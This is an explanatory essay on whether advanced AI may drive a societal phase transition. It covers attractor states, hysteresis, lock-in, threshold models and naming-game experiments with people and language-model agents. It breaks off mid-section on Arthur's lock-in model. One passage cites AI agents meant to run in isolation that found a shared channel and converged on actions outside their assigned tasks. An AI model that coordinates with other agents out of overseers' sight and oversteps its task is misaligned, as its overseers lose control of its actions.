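# Steering advanced AI as a phase transition in society: attractor states, path dependence and lock-in

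## What do phase transition, attractor state and path dependence mean?

Human societies have occasionally moved from one settled way of living to another. For example, foragers became farmers, and few farming societies went back to foraging. Some writers expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to cause a similar change, after which society would settle into a new form. If they are right, what form will that be, and can anyone influence it?

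"Phase transition" comes from physics, "attractor state" from the mathematics of systems that change over time, and "path dependence" from economic history. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Where Is This All Heading?* (2024), Samuel Hammond likens the spread of AI to water turning to ice. In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in how a whole system is organised, which many local interactions produce when a condition passes a critical value. For water at ordinary pressure, the condition is temperature and the critical value is 0 °C. Freezing changes how molecules are arranged through interactions between neighbours, so a single molecule cannot freeze. In a society, people, firms and government offices would take the place of the molecules, each responding to what the others around it do.

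Very clean water can stay liquid well below its freezing point until a crystal forms somewhere and spreads. Conditions can therefore favour a new state for some time before the system moves to it.

### One equation with two resting places

The other basic terms are easiest to learn from an example small enough to work through by hand:

dx/dt = x − x³ + h

Here x is the state of the system, dx/dt is the rate at which x changes, and h is an outside push that can grow or shrink. x rises when the right-hand side is positive, falls when it is negative, and stays the same when it is zero.

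When h = 0, the right-hand side is zero at x = −1, 0 and 1. If a small disturbance moves x from 1 down to 0.9, the right-hand side becomes 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171, which is positive, so x climbs back. If the disturbance moves x up to 1.1 instead, the right-hand side is −0.231 and x falls back. The value 1 is therefore an attractor state, meaning a state, or a recurring pattern of states, that a system moves towards and returns to after small disturbances. By symmetry, so is −1. A heart has a recurring pattern as its attractor, because it never rests at one value but returns to its usual rhythm after a fright. Zero is not an attractor state. If x moves from 0 to 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.099, so x keeps rising towards 1.

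Every starting point above zero leads to 1, and every starting point below zero leads to −1. The starting points that lead to a state are its basin of attraction. This equation can be pictured exactly as a ball in a landscape with two valleys and a ridge between them. The height of the ground at x is x⁴/4 − x²/2 − hx, and x always moves downhill, faster where the slope is steeper. Raising h tilts the landscape down to the right.

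Now suppose the system rests at −1 and h rises slowly. At h = 0.3 the lower attractor has moved only from −1 to −0.79, so an observer who watched x alone would see little change. But the distance between the attractor and the ridge has shrunk from 1 to 0.45. At h = 2/(3√3), about 0.385, the two meet at x = −0.58 and disappear.

The value 0.385 comes from the curve x − x³. For negative x, the curve is lowest at x = −1/√3, where its slope, 1 − 3x², is zero. Its value there is −2/(3√3), or about −0.385. Any h larger than 2/(3√3) lifts that lowest point above zero, so x rises everywhere to the left of the upper attractor, and the system moves to the one attractor that remains, at about 1.15. This makes 0.385 a tipping point, meaning the value of a condition at which a small further change moves the system to another attractor state.

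If h returns to zero, the system slides from 1.15 to 1 and stays there, because 1 is an attractor at h = 0. It returns to the lower state only if h falls below −0.385, where the upper attractor disappears. This is hysteresis, where undoing a change takes more than restoring the earlier conditions. Global Tipping Points' *Appendix 1 Glossary* (2023), written for researchers on climate and society, describes it as the current state depending on history, with different tipping points for a change and its reversal.

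| Push h | Resting value of x as h rises from below | Ridge between the basins | Resting value of x as h falls from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −1.16 | none | −1.16 |
| −0.3 | −1.13 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | −0.21 | 1.09 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 1.13 |
| 0.4 | 1.16 | none | 1.16 |

So for every h between −0.385 and 0.385, the system's current state depends on both the push and its past states.

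*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three ways a system can leave an attractor. One is the case just described, in which a slowly growing push makes the attractor disappear. Another is tipping through noise, in which random disturbances carry the system out of a basin that still exists. In the equation, a single knock has to exceed 1 unit to do this at h = 0, but half a unit is enough at h = 0.3. A system under pressure can therefore jump well before it reaches its tipping point, and the timing will then look accidental.

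Their remaining case is tipping through speed, in which the attractor moves without disappearing and the system fails to keep up with it. *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020), a review that uses the same threefold division, notes that this occurs in a simple energy-balance model of the global climate. The cubic equation cannot produce it when the system starts from the lower state. At x = −0.58 the right-hand side equals h − 0.385, so as long as h stays below 0.385 the system cannot get past that point, however fast h rises. A different model is therefore needed to represent the worry that institutions could absorb the change from AI over fifty years but not over five.

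A system can also recover after passing its tipping point if the change is reversed quickly enough. If h jumps from 0 to 0.5, well past the tipping point, and drops back to 0 within about five units of time, x has not yet crossed the ridge and slides back to −1. This is possible because a tipping point is a value of the condition, and passing it starts a movement that takes time to complete.

### What the symbols could stand for in a society

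In a society, x could be the share of decisions left to machines, scaled so that −1 means people make nearly all of them and 1 means machines do. The push h could be the pressure to automate, measured by how much cheaper or faster firms and ministries find machines than people.

The term x, which drives the system away from the middle, would stand for whatever makes a widespread practice spread further. For example, firms that automate undercut those that do not, and people lose skills they no longer use. The term −x³ would stand for limits that outweigh this effect at the extremes, such as tasks people insist on keeping for themselves.

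In some models, a single number, the average, can represent millions of people. Suppose each person has one of two habits and tends to adopt the more common one. If this tendency is weak, the population's average settles at one value, but if it is strong, the average can settle at either of two, because a majority on either side tends to sustain itself. Close to the point where one resting value gives way to two, the average in many such models follows an equation of this cubic form. Physicists use the same equation for simplified magnets, in which each atom tends to align with its neighbours. This connects the one-variable equation to phase transitions in the strict sense, which require many interacting parts.

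On this reading, automation would become steadily more attractive over a long period while decision-making changed little. A rapid handover would follow, and it would not reverse when the original pressure eased. The Russian article *Что будет после AGI* ("What comes after AGI", 2026) reports one estimate of that pressure, from Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind. He reckons that an intellectual task that takes a billion dollars' worth of computing today might take a thousand dollars' worth in ten years if current trends hold.

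But nobody has measured such an equation for society. Doing so would require an agreed way to count decisions, a long record of both x and h, and preferably several jumps in each direction, and none of these exists. The example also assumes two resting states. Real societies might have one or dozens, or might keep drifting without settling.

A more specific reason for caution is that the equation treats h as set from outside, whereas the use of AI may itself raise the pressure to use more of it, for instance when AI helps to build better AI. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for this effect at the developer Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, METR estimated that Anthropic's internal index of capability rose 1.9 times as fast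 after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano trace much of it to growth in spending and other inputs. Outsiders can hardly settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If AI use does raise the pressure for more, h would keep rising by itself once x began to move, and a model with a fixed h would make the system look easier to hold back than it is.

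The equation, then, fixes what the terms mean and shows that they fit together. It is no evidence that society has a tipping point.

### Path dependence and lock-in

Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on which earlier events happened, or on their order. Both kinds occur in the equation. For example, at h = 0 a system that once received a strong push rests at 1, while one that never did rests at −1, even though both now face the same conditions.

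The same two shocks can lead to opposite outcomes depending on their order. Suppose x starts at −1 and undergoes two sudden shocks, one of +1.2 and one of −1.2, with time to settle after each. If the upward shock comes first, it moves x to 0.2, from which x climbs to 1. The downward shock then moves x to −0.2, from which it falls back to −1. If the downward shock comes first, it moves x to −2.2, from which x returns to −1. The upward shock then moves x to 0.2, from which it climbs to 1.

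Economists explain many cases of path dependence by increasing returns, where each adoption of an option makes the next more attractive. Path dependence doesn't require a cubic equation or a tipping point. It can also be temporary. A hiker who takes the left fork will spend the next hour differently from one who takes the right fork, even if the paths meet again at the summit. "History matters" is therefore a weak claim unless someone specifies for how long and for which outcomes.

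Lock-in concerns how long a state lasts. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define it as an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before, though *What is lock-in?* collects several rival definitions. The jump at h = 0.385 is not yet lock-in on this definition, because a push below −0.385 would reverse it. It becomes lock-in if something about the new state makes such a push very unlikely. For example, by the time machines make most decisions, there might be no government or public with both the power and the wish to press hard in the other direction. The lower state would still be mathematically possible, but hardly any likely course of events would lead there.

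Lock-in can also be good or bad. A durable ban on slavery narrows the range of likely futures, and so would a durable dictatorship.

### Four properties of change that are easy to confuse

A change can be abrupt, irreversible, dependent on early events, or not chosen by anyone. The image of freezing water suggests all four properties together, but a change can have any one of them without the others.

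The *Annex VII Glossary* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2021) calls a change abrupt when it is substantially faster than the changes typical of the system's history. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right at five in the morning on 3 September 1967. The change was abrupt, but officials had planned it for years, no accident of the preceding weeks decided it, and the government could have reversed it at some expense.

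Irreversible change can be slow. A company that mines an ore deposit for a century removes the metal permanently, but it does so deliberately and gradually, and the deposit ends up empty whichever seam the miners open first.

Path dependence means that early events affect later outcomes. If a school buys one of two equally good series of mathematics textbooks and its teachers order the matching volumes in later years, the first purchase affects what pupils use ten years later. But the change happens one class at a time, the teachers decide on every order, and the school could switch to the other series at any time.

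A morning rush-hour traffic jam is a change that nobody chose. It builds up over an hour, clears by mid-morning, and forms again the next day regardless of who set out first.

In debates about AI, these distinctions determine what counts as evidence. A graph of rapid adoption is evidence of how abrupt a change is, but on its own it does not show that the change is irreversible. To show that, one has to ask what it would take to undo the change and who could do it. The IPCC's definition of a tipping point, quoted in Disaster Risk Gateway's *Tipping Point*, distinguishes the two properties by saying that past the threshold a system reorganises "often abruptly and/or irreversibly".

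The case for acting early rests on path dependence. If society would end up in the same state whatever happened first, early action could change only how and when it got there. People may also be able to prevent a change that nobody chose. No driver intends to cause a traffic jam, for example, but Singapore has reduced traffic for decades by charging drivers to use busy roads.

### AGI and superintelligence

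"Advanced AI" covers two levels of capability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Cost matters for a transition in society because a machine that matches an accountant at a hundred times the salary would replace few accountants. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in all domains. Genewein defines it as a system that reliably outperforms large teams of specialists at tasks that take people years.

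People use the terms AGI and superintelligence in different ways, and they disagree about whether either exists yet. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar claim. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, points out that neither man named a definition or a test. On 22 November Elon Musk went further, saying that superintelligence was here. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions. If AGI has to cover all tasks, LeCun's objection applies to claims of AGI too.

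OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, up from 23 per cent in March. Naam calculates from the company's data that agents are 80 per cent reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes. On 20 November the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century problem about prime numbers. Models are weaker at judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

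## Is AI bringing about a phase transition in society?

In a January 2024 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond argues that, if past technological revolutions are any guide, the dangers of AI will come through a reorganisation of society as a whole rather than through one supremely powerful machine. His forecast does not depend on when AGI arrives or whether it already has.

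### Hammond's argument

When water freezes, ice grows outward from scattered points called nucleation sites. Hammond thinks AI is spreading in the same way, from the local to the global. For example, a hospital might start using AI to write discharge letters, and a bank might start using it to check loan applications. Each would have its own reasons, and the organisations that deal with them would then adjust.

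In a material, the correlation length is the distance over which the states of its parts are related. Hammond argues that the internet and social networks lengthened this distance for society, so that people who live far apart can become synchronised in what they believe and do. His example is the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010, when shared outrage turned seemingly dormant societies into revolutionary ones.

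Hammond then separates the direct risks of AI, such as help with making new pathogens, from its second-order effects, which arise as people and institutions adjust to widespread AI. He expects the second-order effects to dominate in the long run and fears that they will pull civilisation towards "a post-human equilibrium that no one individually intended". He says that farming displaced hunting and gathering in this way, and that the printing press and the Reformation together produced a new kind of European. Other writers have since described one such outcome as gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence without anyone seizing power.

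Hammond's last step is more hopeful. He argues that even if civilisation is bound to enter a new phase, the orientation of that phase is still open, and some orientations are better for people than others. Similarly, when iron cools below 770 °C, its atoms line up, but they can do so in any of several directions, and a weak outside magnetic field can determine which. He concludes that people acting together may still influence the result, though he doesn't say how and admits that no one knows for sure.

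This argument combines physics from two different kinds of transition. Nucleation occurs in abrupt transitions such as freezing, where the old state can persist past the critical point and the change shows hysteresis. A correlation length that grows without limit occurs in continuous transitions, such as iron becoming magnetic as it cools, where order builds up smoothly from zero and heating removes it at the same temperature. Anyone testing Hammond's idea has to decide which kind to look for, because only the abrupt kind would make the change hard to undo.

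His historical cases also support some parts of the idea better than others. The spread of farming was unintended and hard to reverse, but it took thousands of years, so it is a poor example of abrupt change. The Arab Spring was abrupt, but *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) questions the popular explanation of it as a cascade. One difficulty with such explanations is that nobody measured beforehand how ready people were to join, so after an uprising it is always possible to suppose that they were ready.

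### The claim that the outcome is inevitable

Hammond wrote partly in reply to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, by the pseudonymous writers Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), sets out the movement's founding ideas. They start from a theory about the origin of life, which holds that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turn it into entropy. They treat evolution, intelligence and capitalism as successive cases of this tendency. A more intelligent civilisation captures more energy, so they conclude that the universe favours it. In Hammond's summary, superhuman AI is an attractor towards which positive feedback pulls any sufficiently advanced civilisation.

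*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* also argues against control from the top. It argues that governments cannot steer a chaotic system well because they see only part of the economy and rely on models simple enough for people to understand. A mistake or a corrupt official at the top of a hierarchy affects everything below, whereas markets try many things at once. The paper supports this with Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises average fitness faster when fitness varies more.

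Some of this is sensible, and the claim that central planning often fails doesn't depend on entropy. But the thermodynamic argument doesn't establish that superhuman AI is inevitable. Thermodynamics determines which states are favoured, but not how quickly a system reaches them. At room temperature and pressure, graphite is more stable than diamond, yet diamonds don't noticeably turn into graphite on human timescales. The text also warns that attempts to keep civilisation as it is would be a "recipe for catastrophic failure". If people can cause that failure, the favoured outcome isn't guaranteed.

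Hammond shares much of the movement's outlook, but he objects that the way matter tends to change doesn't show whether the change is good. For example, AIs could rearrange the solar system into an intricate crystal that is highly ordered but of no use to anyone. He also disagrees with the movement about the facts. Many arrangements of society may be consistent with the same physical laws, so even a strong tendency towards more intelligence would not determine who holds power or what happens to people.

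### How small differences between people can decide a large outcome

Hammond's argument requires a social mechanism that could play the role that forces between molecules play in water. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), provides a simple one. It considers choices whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others make them, such as joining a strike, adopting an invention or leaving a boring lecture. Each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person does.

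Suppose there are 100 people in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. There are now two rioters, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins. A newspaper would report a mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, even though the two crowds differ by only one person.

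The general rule is r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of people who have joined by step t and F[r(t)] is the share whose thresholds are at or below r(t). The process stops where F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve, keeping the average at 25. As he widened the curve, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2.

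The same rule can represent the adoption of AI. Suppose each of 100 competing firms will use AI once enough of the others do. Their thresholds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and better or cheaper AI lowers the average threshold. As the average falls from 30 to 22, the number of firms using AI rises from almost none to about three. At an average of 21, nearly all of them adopt it. If AI then becomes less attractive, and firms use the same thresholds when deciding whether to drop it, nearly all keep it until the average rises to about 79. Adoption in this example has a tipping point and hysteresis, without anyone having to intend the result.

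It also helps to test Hammond's claim about networks. Granovetter found that the effect of giving extra weight to friends depends on the crowd. In the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, almost any pattern of friendship made the riot fragile, and the most common result became a single rioter. In the altered crowd, friendships sometimes made the riot a little larger, though rarely beyond five or ten people, and this effect was largest when each person knew about a quarter of the others. So longer reach does not always make a society easier to tip, because it can also expose people to many others who are not joining.

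Collective behaviour may be more predictable than the one-person difference between the two crowds suggests. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in what individuals do makes cascades less sensitive to such differences. In Granovetter's altered crowd, for example, somebody might join by accident and become the missing second rioter. The original model is more fragile than a real crowd would be because the people in it are perfectly consistent.

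### Experiments with people

Researchers have looked for tipping points in the laboratory, mostly by studying conventions. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members of a group met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the two names matched and lost money if they did not. Participants did not know how large their group was and were not paid for agreement across the whole group, but every group soon settled on one name.

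The experimenters then added confederates who always used a different name. When confederates made up less than 25 per cent of a group, on average only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name by the end. When they made up 25 to 27 per cent, between 72 and 100 per cent of the others switched. One group adopted the new name while another, with just one fewer confederate, did not.

This is good evidence that a small change in a condition can overturn an established convention but, as Centola and colleagues warn, it doesn't show that a quarter of the population is enough to overturn any convention. Their players had no emotional attachment to a name. Other estimates vary widely. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) gives 10 per cent for a standard mathematical model and 30 to 40 per cent for conventions about gender in company leadership,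 and notes that a few dozen committed people sometimes seem to be enough.

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) asked whether one can predict a tipping point. They placed 1,020 people in 54 small societies, most with 20 members. In every round, members met in pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. The experimenters then changed people's rewards one by one until everyone would earn more from green. Anyone who chose a different colour from their partner paid a penalty. The penalty was larger when more of the society was choosing the other colour, so the first people to switch paid the most.

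In their model, the share of people who must switch before the rest have reason to follow is 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p, where b is the benefit of switching and p is the largest penalty. If the benefit is 40 per cent of the penalty, this share is 30 per cent. The model predicted that societies would abandon blue if the share was below about 35 per cent and stay stuck with it otherwise. This was correct for 96 per cent of the societies. When members could set the penalty themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted.

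So social tipping can be predictable. But Andreoni and colleagues chose b and p themselves and told participants how preferences would change. A government trying to make the same prediction about AI would have to estimate the equivalent quantities, which firms and voters would have reasons to hide.

### Experiments with language models

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can play the same game. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested groups of 24 agents, each group running on one of four models. In each round, two agents picked a letter from a list of ten, and each gained 100 points if their letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five encounters, and its instructions did not mention a wider population. With all four models, the group settled on a single letter.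 Groups of up to 200 agents did so too.

The winning letter depended on more than each agent's initial preference. When agents running on Llama 3.1 chose between Q and M, they split almost evenly on their first move. By their third encounter, they chose M about 56 per cent of the time. This small lean, which a developer testing one agent alone would have missed, grew as agents met others who had already picked it up.

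The researchers then added committed agents, which always used the rival letter. The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter was established. In one case a group abandoned its convention without any committed agents. Because 67 per cent is a majority, "tipping by a minority" describes only some of these results.

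Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents discovered anything. Papers on such games are probably in the models' training data, so the agents might be reproducing known results. When they showed the rules to 14 models, most identified the game as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as the best strategy. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

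In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out that the models they asked answered as if they were playing against one partner. If every pair had stuck with its first success, the population would have split among many letters. An agent following a memorised script would also have no reason to give up an established letter just because a few others kept using a different one. This answer is convincing about the reversals, which are harder to explain by memorisation than the initial agreement.

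The objection is serious when language models are used as stand-ins for people, and *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls such simulations "emerging but still unreliable". It is less serious when the aim is to learn how populations of AI agents behave, because agents in real use will have the same training data.

*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a successor study, supports the view that a convention has no fixed strength of its own. It combined experiments on four other models with a mathematical model of large populations. For one pair of conventions, a committed group of 3 per cent could move the population from one to the other, but moving it back took more than 63 per cent. Some changes were possible only through a third convention. However, fewer than one in ten routes through a single intermediate convention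 took less total effort than the direct route. Still, a society that is secure against one alternative may be vulnerable to a series of smaller changes, which testing only direct challenges would not reveal.

### What a naming game can show about a society

A naming game can show that people or programs with no leader and no view of the whole group can settle on a shared practice, and that a gradual rise in committed opposition can abruptly overturn it. This makes Hammond's comparison harder to dismiss as wordplay.

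But the game leaves out most of what people worry about with AI. All the names are equally good, so players lose nothing when one replaces another, except the effort of switching. The players also have equal power, because Centola and colleagues wanted to study influence that comes from commitment rather than wealth or authority. The companies that build advanced AI have plenty of wealth and authority. A government can also change a convention by passing a law, as Sweden did when it switched to driving on the right, without waiting for a critical mass of drivers.

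The players in the game also stay the same throughout, whereas in Hammond's worst case the transition changes who takes part in society and what they can do. But the game more closely resembles settings where AI agents already work together. Flint and colleagues cite a case in which agents that were supposed to run in isolation found a shared channel, developed conventions within hours, and within days converged on a course of action outside their assigned tasks.

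### The case for gradual change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against a sudden transition in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they see it as comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but remained tools under human control. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and the slower process of organisations adopting those products and rearranging work around them.

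Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners who simply replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned buildings and jobs around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, because organisations have to retrain staff, change procedures and decide who is liable for mistakes. They expect safety requirements to slow adoption further in medicine and other fields where errors can kill.

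Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that professionals can start using a chatbot without waiting for their institutions to reorganise, and that AI that does research could speed up its own development. The first point weakens the comparison with electricity, which factories could not try out so easily. The comparison still partly holds, because a doctor who consults a chatbot works in a hospital whose rules, budget and staffing are unchanged.

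Narayanan and Kapoor have since stressed that "normal" does not mean minor or predictable. In late 2025 they wrote an article with members of the AI Futures Project. The two sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it were developed and deployed soon. So they disagree mostly about whether such systems are near and how quickly organisations would hand work over to them.

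In terms of Granovetter's model, the disagreement is also about how much one organisation's decision to adopt AI depends on what others do. If firms adopt AI when their own staff and procedures are ready, adoption will rise smoothly as more firms become ready. If they adopt mainly because rivals have done so, adoption could grow slowly for a long time and then surge. Narayanan and Kapoor have good evidence that internal obstacles are large. But rivalry can be strong even where obstacles are large, and in that case slow early adoption would be weak evidence about later adoption.

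### Why fast growth is not a phase transition

Measures of capability have been rising quickly. OpenAI's estimate of its agents' success at short research tasks doubled in about seven months. Measures of adoption depend heavily on what one counts. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Use has grown since then, so these figures do not describe 2026, but they show why the number of users, or of firms that have tried AI, is a poor guide to how far work has changed.

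Neither kind of figure can establish a phase transition on its own. An exponential curve follows the same rule at every point, so there is no critical value at which the system starts to behave differently. If a capability doubles every year, for example, each year's increase is larger than all the earlier increases combined, so any year can feel like a break with the past.

Many technologies spread along an S-shaped curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. Ahmed, in *AI and the Global Phase-Shift*, calls such a change a phase transition within an industry, and expects AI to spread this way and to be practically unstoppable. The usual equation for an S-curve makes the rate of growth proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the share of people who have adopted the technology. From any starting share above zero, x climbs to 1. Because this is the only attractor state, the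 equation has no tipping point between attractors and no hysteresis. Ahmed's looser use of the term is harmless as long as nobody takes an S-curve as evidence of a phase transition in the stricter sense.

Steady exponential progress in AI can nevertheless cause a phase transition, just as a steady fall in temperature causes water to freeze. In the example of the 100 firms, AI could improve at a constant rate while the number of users hardly changed, until the average threshold fell below about 21. Identifying a phase transition therefore requires measuring how society responds to better AI, which a graph of AI progress alone cannot show.

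### What would count as evidence

One sign of a phase transition would be a large change in behaviour after a small change in the capability or price of AI. To distinguish this from an S-curve, researchers would have to compare cases with slightly different conditions. If AI became 5 per cent cheaper in two similar industries, and one reorganised almost completely while the other hardly changed, that would suggest a tipping point between them. If both changed by a few per cent, that would suggest ordinary gradual adoption.

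Hysteresis would be stronger evidence of a phase transition. It would mean that people did not return to what they did before when AI was taken away or became more expensive. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, but people had been using it for only a few months and could easily do without it. A long interruption in an office that had relied on AI for years would be a better test. If the staff no longer knew how to do the work, or the office had no staff left to do it, the office would not go back to its old way of working even if labour cost the same as before.

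Another possible sign is slower recovery from shocks. As a system approaches an abrupt tipping point, the forces that return it to its attractor state weaken. In the simple equation with two attractor states, a small disturbance shrinks by half in about 0.35 units of time when there is no outside push. At a push of 0.38, close to the tipping point, this takes about 3.6 units. Scientists who study lakes and climates look for this slowing in their records, along with larger and longer-lasting fluctuations. A comparable sign in society might be that each time an automated service fails, people take longer to resume the work themselves.

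Such signals may fail for a single society. They require a long record of the right quantity, collected in the same way while conditions change slowly. For AI the record is short, and the technology may change faster than institutions recover from a disturbance. Slower recovery also doesn't predict a jump caused by one large shock, since the shock can push the system out of its attractor state while that state is still stable. And recovery can slow for other reasons, such as a recession or a shortage of trained staff, which would cause false alarms.

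Granovetter's model shows why one history provides so little information. He imagined a city with equal numbers of people at every threshold from 0 to 99 per cent, and drew crowds of 100 from it at random. In just over half of these crowds, at most one person rioted, because the sample contained no instigator or nobody willing to be second. An observer who saw one peaceful crowd might conclude that the city was safe. Observing many crowds would reveal the danger, but we can watch advanced AI arrive in only one global society.

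Unlike water, people can also hear a warning and act on it. Barrie and Törnberg recall the sociologist Anthony Giddens's point that the concepts of social science become part of the practices they describe. A forecast that firms are about to rush to adopt AI could cause the rush, because each firm would expect its rivals to move. It could also lead a parliament to prevent the rush, which would make the forecast look wrong.

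If transitions begin locally, as Hammond describes, researchers should see them first in particular professions, cities or government departments. There are thousands of these to compare, which would help with part of this problem. Customer support or translation might tip while nursing did not. Nobody has yet shown a critical value and hysteresis in any such field, so it is still unknown whether AI is causing a phase transition in the strict sense. The gradual adoption seen in many places doesn't rule one out.

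### Does the metaphor hide political choices?

Another objection to talk of phase transitions is political: it makes decisions look like natural events beyond anyone's control. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare a text by a group that fears human extinction from AI, an accelerationist manifesto and a statement from critics of AI's present harms. They argue that all three rest on narratives in which the path of AI is largely settled. In their view, this narrows the policies people consider, and hospitals, police forces and banks then introduce AI as though they had no choice. A comparison of three texts cannot show how much such language affects real decisions, but Oldenburg and Papyshev also cite earlier research which found that policy papers from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable.

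The objection applies most clearly to e/acc, which Studio Dirt describes as capitalism "encoded as a force of nature". It applies less to Hammond, because he insists that the direction is open, but his comparison can still mislead. Water molecules are all alike and have no choice about freezing, whereas the nucleation sites in AI are a few identifiable companies that build the most capable systems, and a few governments could restrict them. The "temperature" also depends partly on policy, including what governments subsidise, whom courts hold liable and what firms are allowed to automate.

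This is a reason to include the political choices in the model rather than give up models. In the experiments by Andreoni and colleagues, the tipping point depended on the penalty for not conforming, and in some of the societies the members chose that penalty. A professional body that punishes doctors for ignoring an AI's advice, or for following it, is setting a similar penalty and so helps determine whether its profession tips.

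## How do early events come to decide later outcomes?

If a profession or a country can tip in either of two directions, a minor early event may decide which. Economists have studied this possibility since the 1980s. Their theory, which they modelled with urns of coloured balls, has held up better than their historical example, the typewriter.

### The Pólya urn

The Pólya urn, named after George Pólya, is a simple model of increasing returns. It starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball without looking, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this. Each draw makes that colour more likely to be drawn next time.

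Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one black ball, and each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls swings widely at first. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, no single draw can move the share by even a tenth of a percentage point, so it settles down, but it can settle anywhere. Scott Page's *Path Dependence* (2006) works through the first few draws. The chance of drawing three reds and then a black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, or 1/20. The chance of drawing a black and then three reds is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 1/20. Three reds and one black can come in four orders, so the chance of getting them in some order is one in five. The chances of getting four reds, two, one or none are also one in five each. After any number of draws, every possible number of reds is equally likely, so an urn that ends up 80 per cent red had no tendency towards red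 beforehand.

Early draws matter most. If the first ball drawn is red, red's expected long-run share rises from 50 to 67 per cent. If the urn already holds 50 balls of each colour, drawing a red ball raises that share from 50 to only 50.5 per cent.

Neither colour drives out the other in this urn, because that would take stronger increasing returns. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) cites a theorem by Brian Arthur and colleagues about urns in which increasing returns have no upper limit. One colour's share is then certain to approach 100 per cent, though nobody can tell in advance which colour.

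### Arthur's model of adoption

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) replaces the balls with people who make choices. Suppose technologies A and B compete for users who arrive one at a time, and each newcomer is equally likely to be an A-lover or a B-lover. Before anyone has adopted either, A-lovers value A at 20 and B at 10, and B-lovers value them the other way round. Each adoption adds 1 to that technology's value for all later users, perhaps because more people learn to repair it. Newcomers take whichever technology is worth more to them when they arrive. If the two are equal, A-lovers take A and B-lovers take B.

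When A has 30 users and B has 25, a B-lover would get 40 from A and 45 from B, so they choose B. When A has 36 users and B still has 25, a B-lover would get 46 from A and 45 from B, so they choose A. From then on, both kinds of user choose A, so its lead can only grow.

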